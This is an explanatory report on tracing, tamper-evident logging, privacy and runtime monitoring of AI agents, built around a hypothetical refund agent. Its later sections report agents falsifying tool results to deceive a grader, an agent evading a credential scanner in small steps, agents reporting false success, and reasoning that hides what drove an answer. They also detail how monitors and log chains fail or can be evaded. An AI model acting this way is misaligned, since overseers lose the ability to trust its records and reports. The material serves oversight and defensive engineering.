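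Span 9 shows why the human check did not help. The employee took 14 seconds and could not have noticed the kettle, because her screen didn't list it. The retailer therefore needs to fix both the index and the approval screen. It can also search for every other refund that used revision 7 after 2 November.

The trace gives both sides a record of what the agent told the customer, but it doesn't settle whether she must repay the money. It also doesn't show why the model produced its output. Wang (2026) likewise notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that agent traces in general can let people reconstruct the steps of a task without exposing the model's private reasoning.

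### How the same trace could mislead

Suppose the log had named the policy document but not its revision. The engineer would have opened the current policy, found no rule that allowed the refund, and concluded that the model had invented one. She might then have spent a week rewording the model's instructions while the index kept supplying the old text.

A deployer often requests a model by a general name, and the developer decides which dated version handles the request. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives the example of a request for gpt-4o handled by a version from August 2024. If the log records only the requested name, it doesn't show when the version changed.

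Auditors must also account for changes that suppliers make. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 audit requirements from published research, surveyed 128 practitioners about them, and added one on external components and suppliers in response to their comments. The survey measured what practitioners thought relevant, and nobody has yet tested the list in real audits. But the added requirement fits the refund agent, because other companies can change its model, and perhaps its payment service, without asking the retailer.

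Inaccurate clocks can mislead an investigator as badly as missing versions can. The employee approved the refund at 14:02:26.1 and the payment followed 0.4 seconds later. If the payment service's clock ran two seconds slow, its record would read 14:02:24.5. The agent would appear to have paid before anyone approved, and the investigator could conclude that it had evaded its controls. Synchronising every machine to the same time source, and logging how far each clock has drifted, makes this mistake less likely. The parent links would not show which event came first, because the approval and the payment have the same parent. Issuing an approval number that the payment request must carry is more reliable, because the payment then cannot come before the approval.

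The word "success" is the hardest of these problems to notice. The payment service used it correctly, since it had received a valid request and sent the money. In OpenTelemetry's format, software adds an error field only when an operation ends in an error, so none of the eleven spans would have one. Only the warehouse's record shows the mistake, so the retailer has to log the refund's request number with both the payment and the inspection, and use separate fields for whether the payment went through and whether it was right.

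### What OpenTelemetry's conventions supply

Telemetry from different suppliers is hard to combine if one calls a field "model" and another calls the same field "engine". OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names, called semantic conventions, to avoid this. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and both the requested and the responding model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for each tool's name and each call's identifier, arguments and result. It also specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document.

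By default, the telemetry software should not record messages, tool arguments or results, because they may contain sensitive data. If a retailer kept the default settings, the trace of the disputed case would show that the refund tool ran for about 15 seconds without an error, but not the amount or the order number. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The retailer can also record the order number, amount and policy revision as separate fields without copying the conversation.

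Automatic instrumentation, which adds telemetry without changes to the application's code, may also miss the refund tool altogether, because applications often run tools in their own code. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls the automatic software does not cover. Some companies collect telemetry at a gateway, a program that all traffic to the models passes through. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, acknowledges that gateways miss retrieval and tool use inside the application.

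OpenTelemetry's published field lists for agent and tool spans have no fields for the version of the standing instructions, a permission decision or an employee's approval, so the retailer has to define those itself. It could record the warehouse's finding in the standard event for evaluation results, but the evaluation itself has to be done outside OpenTelemetry.

The conventions are also still changing. A working group started work on them in April 2024, and Greptime lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 alone renamed the field for the model's provider and replaced the way software records chat history. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. According to Wang, they still had the status "Development" and no official release on 21 August.

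Existing software should keep emitting the old names until its operator chooses the new ones, so a company's logs can easily contain both. A search for the new provider field would then silently miss every record that uses the old one. Duggan (2026) criticizes OpenTelemetry as a whole in *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)*. He complains that newcomers meet many "experimental" labels and roughly six ways to do any given task, though he respects the project's independence from vendors. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) reports that adding telemetry to each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the result.

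Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry, considers the core concepts settled enough to build on. That seems right for the retailer, since inventing its own names would require just as much maintenance and leave it with fewer compatible tools. But the retailer should record which version of the conventions each trace uses, and replay a known session after every software update to check that all the fields still arrive.

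### Linking records held by different companies

The refund trace includes a span from the payment service, which a separate company may run, and the model's developer has its own records. These records can be linked only if the companies exchange identifiers while the request is in progress.

To link spans from different services, the calling software usually sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with each request, in a standard format called W3C Trace Context. The receiving service uses them to label its spans. Greptime reports that without this, agents and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, produced separate, unlinked traces. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39. If both sides pass the identifiers on, the tool server's span appears beneath the agent's.

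The retailer cannot make other companies keep its trace identifier, so it should also record the identifiers they issue. The developer's service typically returns one with each model response, and the developer's support staff can use it to find the call. The payment service can likewise look up a refund request by its number.

An agent identifier stays the same across all of an agent's tasks, while a trace identifier covers only one. If the refund agent's identifier is a credential that only it uses, the payment company can list every payment the agent requested, or block them all. If five of the retailer's programs share one credential, the company can't separate the agent's payments from those of the other four, or block the agent without blocking them too.

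Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, explains that within Microsoft's products, each managed agent gets an identity in the customer's directory, with named owners and sign-in logs. That identity connects the agent's records in the security, directory and administration tools because all three use the same directory. Two companies usually don't share a directory, and many retailers could name an agent "refund-agent", so the retailer and the payment company need a written mapping between their identifiers. The payment company should also log the credential it verified, since anyone can type a name into a request.

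Agents that delegate work need further logging rules. If the refund agent asks a second agent to assess fraud, the second agent should have its own name and the refund agent should record the handoff, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company. Otherwise, Honeycomb's display lists the steps under "Unknown". Every span also needs the conversation's identifier to be grouped with the rest of that conversation.

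Records can remain unlinked even when they contain identifiers. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a change request for the web publishing system's AI features, describes software that put its identifiers into tags with undocumented prefixes. Each dashboard needed its own code to decode the prefixes, and the developers had already shipped a new prefix that no existing tool could read. The request proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation field instead.

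### The cost of keeping everything

Assume that the refund agent's average session produces 20 events of 4 kilobytes (KB) each. At a million sessions a day, the log grows by

1,000,000 × 20 × 4 KB = 80 gigabytes (GB) a day

and 180 days of records take up 14.4 terabytes (TB). At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about 290 dollars a month. A service that makes logs quickly searchable costs more. If it charged 50 cents for each gigabyte it received, the bill would be 40 dollars a day, or less than the price of one blender.

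Storing every model input in full can make the total much larger, because software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. In Greptime's sample trace, the second model call has 2,841 input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and 1,523 of them repeat the first call. If a session has six model calls and the input grows by 1,500 tokens each time, from 1,500 to 9,000, the inputs total 31,500 tokens, or about 126 KB at four characters a token, but contain only 36 KB of different text. The retailer can instead store each message once and record the order in which the software assembled them. A hash of each full input (a short fingerprint computed from the text) would let an engineer confirm that she has reconstructed it exactly.

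Photographs take up more storage than text. If a quarter of customers upload a two-megabyte picture of the damage, the pictures add 500 GB a day, over six times as much as everything else.

### The price of sampling

Many operators reduce these costs by keeping only a random sample of sessions. This works well for estimating averages. A 10% sample of the refund agent's traffic is 100,000 sessions a day, which is enough to estimate a 20% refund rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

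Keeping a random sample of sessions works badly for investigations. A fraudster might try four versions of a false story in four sessions and be paid in the fifth. If the retailer keeps each session independently with probability s, the chance that it has at least one of the five is 1 − (1 − s)⁵, and the chance that it has all five is s⁵.

| Share of sessions kept | Storage over 180 days | At least one of the five | All five |
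|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 TB | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10% | 1.44 TB | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 7.2 TB | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 13 TB | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 100% | 14.4 TB | 100% | 100% |

At a 10% sampling rate, the retailer will more likely than not have no record of the incident. Even at 90%, it has a 41% chance of missing part of it. Sampling at 10% would save about 260 dollars a month in storage at the assumed price, little more than the disputed refund.

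A retailer with far more data could choose what to keep after each session ends. At the start, the software has little information beyond the type of operation and which model it will call, which isn't enough to predict whether anyone will dispute the refund. At the end, it can keep every session with a payment, a refusal, a human intervention or a blocked action. Blocked actions are worth keeping because they are often near misses, which RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists among the things that monitoring should detect. This rule would keep the fraudster's fifth session. But if the first four looked like ordinary questions about the returns policy, and the retailer kept 10% of such sessions, it would have all four in only one of every 10,000 such incidents.

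It could instead keep a short record of every session and the full text of only some. At half a kilobyte per event, the short records would take up 1.8 TB over 180 days. An engineer could use them to find all five sessions through the fraudster's account and see which tools the agent used, but she might never learn what the fraudster wrote.

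## Keeping logs trustworthy, private and available

Even short records help the engineer only if nobody has altered them and they still exist when she needs them. Keeping them also reduces the privacy of the customers they describe, up to a million a day.

### Who writes the record

Suppose the refund agent runs in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files, and keeps its log there. If the agent can run commands in the container, or an attacker controls the agent, the log is only as trustworthy as the agent. The payment service's list of refunds is better evidence, because the agent can add to it only by requesting a payment and cannot edit it. The developer's record of calls to the model and the cloud provider's network records have the same advantage.

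In a hypothetical case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep a separate log. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm it in the chat window, and the gateway's log shows that it was sent, but the permission server's log contains no approval for it. If that log is complete, the email disproves the firm's statement. An auditor with only the agent's log could have mistaken the click for an approval.

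Zhao invented these records for teaching, but the same separation matters for the employee's approval in the disputed blender refund.

### Falsified transcripts

Investigators had to work with unreliable records after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each transcript recorded one agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports clear evidence of falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or result did not match what had happened, in at least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%).

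All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving an automated grader, not people.

OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion or of an unauthorised message board that the agents shared, so the 7% does not estimate the rate among the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. The figure may also be too low for the selected transcripts, because the investigators searched them with an AI model that they know missed some cases, and they could not rule out subtler falsification.

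Some agents also noticed that they could edit or delete log files inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that these files were not their real transcripts. The investigators found no agent that had edited its real transcript afterwards, though they could not rule it out.

OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This conflicts with METR's finding if the graders and monitors read the same transcripts as METR, because those transcripts contain false results. METR guesses that a grader checking how the agents had solved their tasks would have used those transcripts, although OpenAI ran no such check in this evaluation. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it, or if its monitors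 read a different record.

OpenAI does not specify which in its report, and METR had not seen the report before publishing. On the plainest reading, the two conflict. OpenAI could settle this by stating which records its monitors read and which software writes them.

However, the agents had to take steps to prepare the falsification, and these appear in their transcripts. OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about deception as highly explicit. A monitor could have noticed the preparation by reading a whole transcript, but not by checking only a falsified command and its result.

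### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes or deletions. Engineers usually begin with append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones and prevents their deletion. The refund software would have permission only to add entries. But an administrator, or someone with an administrator's password, may be able to lift the restriction, so the log also needs a way to reveal changes.

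In a hash chain, each log entry stores a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also includes the entry's sequence number in the calculation.

In a toy hash chain, each log entry records one refund. Its hash is the last three digits of 37 times the sum of the previous entry's hash, its own sequence number and the refund amount. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

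| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 dollars | (0 + 1 + 89) × 37 = 3,330 | 330 |
| 2 | 240 dollars | (330 + 2 + 240) × 37 = 21,164 | 164 |
| 3 | 60 dollars | (164 + 3 + 60) × 37 = 8,399 | 399 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second refund to 40 dollars. The calculation for entry 2 now gives (330 + 2 + 40) × 37 = 13,764, so its hash should be 764, but the recorded hash is 164. If he writes 764 into entry 2, entry 3 no longer matches. Its hash should now be 599, from (764 + 3 + 60) × 37 = 30,599, but the log has 399. To hide one change, he has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the end of the log.

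With the toy formula, it is easy to alter an entry without changing the result. For example, a refund of 1,240 dollars in entry 2 also gives 164. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results can be 78 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same result.

But a computer can recalculate the chain very quickly. If the intruder also replaces 399 with 599, the log is consistent again and a check of the log alone will find nothing. The last entry is the easiest to alter because no entry follows it. The intruder could also delete entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safeguard for AI agents used in genome design, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The shortened log would therefore look as if entry 3 had not been added yet.

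### Checkpoints held by somebody else

To catch these changes, the retailer can regularly send a checkpoint, made up of the latest hash and the number of entries, to an outside party the intruder does not control. If the checkpoint is "3 entries, 399", neither the rewritten log ending in 599 nor the shortened log with two entries will match it. The outside party could be a timestamping service, a public log, or a storage account with different administrators, and it does not need any customer data.

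*BioFirewall*'s software can also compute the hashes with a secret key, which stops an intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key. It does not stop the log's owner, who has both write access and the key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log. That matters when the retailer is a party to the dispute. An outside checkpoint also makes it harder for the retailer to show different versions of the log to different people.

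The interval between checkpoints determines how many log entries an intruder can still rewrite. The refund agent produces 20 million entries a day, or about 14,000 a minute, so a checkpoint every five minutes leaves up to 70,000 recent entries unprotected. A checkpoint every minute reduces that to 14,000 and adds little data, since each checkpoint is only a few dozen bytes long.

### Missing and false entries

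If the software had never recorded the 240-dollar refund, a chain of the other two records would still pass every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agents' audit trails, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of the events that reach the recorder. A chain would also preserve the falsified results in the OpenAI transcripts, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

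Zhao therefore treats completeness separately from integrity, and tests it against a record that the agent does not write. *Hearsay* (2026) describes how to build such a record outside the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Every harness has to call the model, so a process that the harness does not control can record each request and reply in an outside log. A program then compares this log with the harness's own record. An entry missing from the harness's record is an omission, and one that appears only there is a fabrication or a rewrite. The comparison has to be automatic, because people or programs that only read the outside log answered questions about a run no better than before. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, which are evidence only that the agent said them.

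The retailer could similarly compare the agent's log with the payment service's list every night, matching entries by request number. A payment without a log entry would indicate an omission, and a logged refund without a payment would indicate a false entry or a failed payment. The comparison would not reveal that the agent had told someone a stranger's address, because no payment was involved, but the model-side log would contain that reply. Neither log would show an action that bypassed both the model's interface and the payment service, and Zhao accepts that no audit can rule out an action that avoided every recorded path.

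A claim about an agent is therefore much easier to disprove than to confirm. An auditor can disprove "a person approves every refund above 200 dollars" by finding one such refund with no approval in the complete approval log. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a complete list of these refunds and a valid approval for each.

### Gaps in the record

If part of the approval log is missing, the auditor may be unable to decide either way. In Zhao's invented case, this happens with an email because the firm lost an hour of the permission server's log while moving its storage.

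Most of the OpenAI transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, apparently in part because containers had reset and erased recent history. METR estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

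The retailer can reduce such losses by sending each entry out of the container as soon as the software creates it, and by keeping a second copy under different administrators. The second copy is necessary even with checkpoints, because they can reveal that someone altered an entry but cannot restore the original.

It also has to decide what the agent should do when the logging service fails. If refunds continue, a thief can disable the logs before stealing. If the whole agent stops, a minor logging fault leaves every customer without help. One reasonable rule is to let the agent keep answering questions but hold any refund it cannot log.

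### What privacy protection costs an investigation

Each extra copy of the logs gives intruders another target. Customers send the refund agent their addresses and photographs of their homes, and some explain a medical reason for returning a product. Others paste in card numbers or passwords. Tool results can include access keys that would let a thief into other systems. One breach can expose 30 million conversations if the retailer keeps them in full for 30 days, and 180 million if it keeps them for 180 days.

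| Measure | How it protects customers | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | A thief finds fewer names, card numbers and keys | Details that turn out to matter; the software will also miss some personal data |
| Restricted access | Fewer employees, and fewer stolen passwords, can open the text | Time, while somebody approves the request |
| Short retention | A breach exposes fewer conversations | Evidence of any fraud discovered after the deadline |
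| Zero-retention contract with the developer | The developer has no stored copy to lose or hand over | An independent record of what the model received and produced |
| Aggregate analysis | Staff read summaries of many conversations | The facts of any single case |

The retailer can combine these measures. It could replace each customer's name with a consistent code, so that an engineer can still connect five sessions by the same fraudster. It could delete full conversations after 30 days and keep the short records for 180. The warehouse normally inspects a parcel within days, so 30 days would cover most disputes about damaged goods, but if a customer challenged a card payment months later, the conversation would already have been deleted.

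*aiAuthZ* allows content to be deleted from a log that nobody can alter. It encrypts the content and builds the chain from a hash of the content and the decision taken. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its checks and shows each decision. Someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched, so the software should add a random value to short texts before hashing them, and erase that value when it erases the content.

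Zero retention protects privacy but makes the integrity of the remaining logs harder to check. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company never logs inputs or outputs for business customers on its zero-retention service. A retailer on this service can still run its own recorder between the harness and the model, but it may then hold the only full record of its agent's conversations. A customer who distrusts the retailer would have no copy from the model's developer to compare with that record.

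### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to study how people used its Claude models while protecting their privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains that a language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out personal details. The system then groups similar descriptions and summarizes each group. It discards groups with few conversations or users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another language model then rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5.

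*Urania* (2025) argued that these protections are heuristic. They depend on how well language models follow instructions, so nobody can say exactly how much privacy they guarantee. It proposed a method based on differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result. In the standard definition, adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can increase by at most about 10.5%. Clio's designers had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to detailed written summaries.

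*CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output. A retailer that uses similar summaries should therefore restrict access to them too, and not assume they are anonymous.

Both methods hide individuals by design, so they are poor at catching a single fraudster. If he used a new false story in five sessions, a minimum group size of 50 would keep those sessions out of the summaries. The story would probably appear as a group if a thousand people copied it, and an engineer could then ask for access to those conversations.

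### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also override a company's retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to build their AI models. OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days, and to remove business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. The publishers suing OpenAI accused it of destroying evidence through this automatic deletion. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to save the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

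The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and business customers who used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, and it did not affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI stored no records of their conversations. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI also warned that keeping logs longer would create new data breach risks. OpenAI moved the saved data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

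OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

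The publishers also wanted to see the preserved logs. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. She refused to reconsider in December, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports. In her view, OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when those details were removed and a court order protected the material. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

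In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, which had argued that the court was making it keep too much data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its ability to search them. A lawyer for the publishers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). These are one side's allegations, and the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

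The retailer that runs the refund agent could face the same conflict if customers sued over wrongful refusals. Suppose it normally deletes conversations after 30 days, and a court suspends all deletion for 135 days. The retailer would end up holding 165 million conversations instead of 30 million, most of them irrelevant to the lawsuit. If its software can suspend deletion only for conversations about refused refunds, the retailer can propose a narrower order to the court.

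The retailer should build that function in advance and tell customers that a legal order can delay deletion. It should also write down its normal deletion schedule, including any minimum periods set by law, and follow it consistently. If it shortens the schedule just after a complaint, the customers' lawyers will probably call that destruction of evidence.

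## Monitoring behaviour as it happens

A runtime monitor checks an agent's conversation while it is going on, when somebody can still stop the agent from paying a fraudster. A review of the stored conversation may reveal the payment only months later. Three figures describe the monitor's accuracy: recall is the share of bad events it flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags, and precision is the share of flagged events that are actually bad. Many monitors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the monitor flags an event. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

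### Six kinds of monitor

The table lists the main kinds of monitoring roughly in order of cost, though reading a model's internal states can cost less than running a separate classifier.

| Monitor | Input | Output | Typical errors | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and limits | Structured fields, such as an amount or an order's owner | Allow, block or hold | Misses whatever the rule's author did not foresee | Harms that a number or a permission can define |
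| Trained classifier | Text, or measurements taken at each step | A score | Misses cases unlike its training examples | Heavy traffic with many labelled examples |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers as it processes text | A score for each piece of text | As for classifiers, and a change of model can invalidate it | Organisations that run the model themselves |
| Second model reviewing actions | The user's request, the proposed action and a policy | Allow or block, with a reason | Misjudges what the user authorised | Actions too varied for rules |
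| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The model's written reasoning, usually with its actions | A type of problem and its severity | Misses problems that the reasoning leaves out | Cases that depend on why the agent acted |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer's screen displays | A decision | Haste, fatigue and missing context | A few important decisions |

### Fixed rules

The refund agent already has several fixed rules, including the 200-dollar approval threshold and the check on who owns an order, which apply however persuasive a customer is. OpenAI also uses fixed rules to control network access for Codex, its coding agent. Its policy allows connections to expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

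Rules also run very quickly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) timed a rule-based monitor at a median of 7 microseconds per task, against 3.6 seconds of model time for the task itself. But the study also found that the quality of the rules varied widely. In one run, 56% of all answers were wrong. Among the answers held back by one group of checks, 85% were wrong. For another group, the figure was only 24%, which is worse than choosing answers at random. The second group's pattern for finding numbers also matched list numbering and parts of dates.

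People also write rules that are too broad, often to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed any program in Python or a similar language to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

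A rule can also perfectly enforce the wrong policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on agents, warns that even the most sophisticated checker gives false assurance if its specification is wrong. In the disputed blender refund, a rule based on revision 7 of the returns policy would have approved the full 240 dollars.

### Classifiers and activation probes

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. Anthropic uses classifiers against jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model break its safety rules. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how large developers screen their traffic, reports that an early version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by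 23.7%.

Much of the later work has gone into reducing that cost. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers, so it reuses work the model has already done. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

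Anthropic's newer system runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends only what it flags to a stronger check. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic estimates the extra computing at about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the design, found that its best probe alone resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model. In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes did better than language models and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the least certain 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though the error bars were wide.

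A more elaborate probe also keeps a running summary of earlier text, so its score reflects the whole conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Reflection AI's Beam model. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless agent sessions. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions, while a language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

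The probe would probably score below 93.1% in use. Language models labelled the passages, and the process skipped any passage whose candidate labels disagreed, so the score leaves out many of the hardest cases. The test also concerned computer attacks, for which the researchers had over a million labelled passages. Few retailers have nearly that many examples of refund fraud.

The retailer could not run a probe anyway, because the developer hosts the model and does not share its activations. It could train a classifier on text or on telemetry from each step, but would have to recalibrate the classifier whenever the model changed. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) calibrated a telemetry monitor on one model and moved it to another. On the second model, the monitor did little better than chance at telling bad runs from healthy ones, and it raised alarms on 75% of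 the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on that model largely restored its accuracy.

### A second model that reviews actions

Some actions are too varied for rules or a small classifier to judge, so developers use another language model. The best published figures are for coding agents. These agents normally work in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks they can reach, and ask the user before doing anything outside it.

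*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced many requests for human approval with a reviewing model. In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

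On synthetic tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions. It also blocked 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when only three types of attack were counted. The rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included deletions and data tampering, though they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's reviewer for agent actions. The reviewer first runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then reasons carefully only about the actions this check flags. Anthropic tested it on real mistakes as well as synthetic ones. The complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

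In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, and a customer who writes "please sort out my order" has not asked for a refund on every item.

Anthropic gives this reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the reviewer. However, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. For the refund agent, the fixed check on order ownership addresses this problem.

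Reviewing one action at a time can also miss harm that develops over several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got around a scanner blocking its use of a credential by taking steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session while the user examines it.

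A smaller model can sometimes be a better monitor than a larger one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed, as the refund agent would if it announced a refund that never went through. When each method could flag 10% of cases, a detector based on the structure of the agent's record found 72% of these failures, while the best language-model judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, so it would be more useful for choosing which cases to review than for blocking actions.

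### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a program, usually another language model, reads that reasoning for signs of unwanted behaviour. This can catch problems that actions alone do not reveal. Suppose the refund agent refuses an honest claim and cites the returns policy. The refusal looks routine, but the agent might have written in its reasoning that customers who write in broken English are usually lying.

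OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many highly destructive acts, but not to be able to tell whether a model did poorly on purpose or by mistake.

This need not conflict with Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from its reviewer, because the two monitors have different purposes. Anthropic's reviewer checks whether the user authorised an action, and it did worse when given the explanations and the tool results. Authorisation depends mostly on the request and the action, and the agent's justification can distract from both. The agent's reasoning may still help a monitor that checks why the agent acted. Anthropic describes the two approaches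 as complementary.

The method works only if the reasoning contains the relevant evidence, and Astra's reasoning contained less of it than that of OpenAI's previous model. Astra's reasoning was also shorter and more often almost empty. On some health questions, a change the testers made influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave a different explanation in its reasoning.

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less revealing reasoning, so fewer flags would be weak evidence of better behaviour. The same problem applies to classifiers and probes. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and it is still investigating why Astra has more control over what it writes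 in its reasoning.

A more basic difficulty for deployers is that developers often provide only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra for the system card, found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. The retailer should check how often it receives summaries before it builds a monitor that depends on them.

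### Human review

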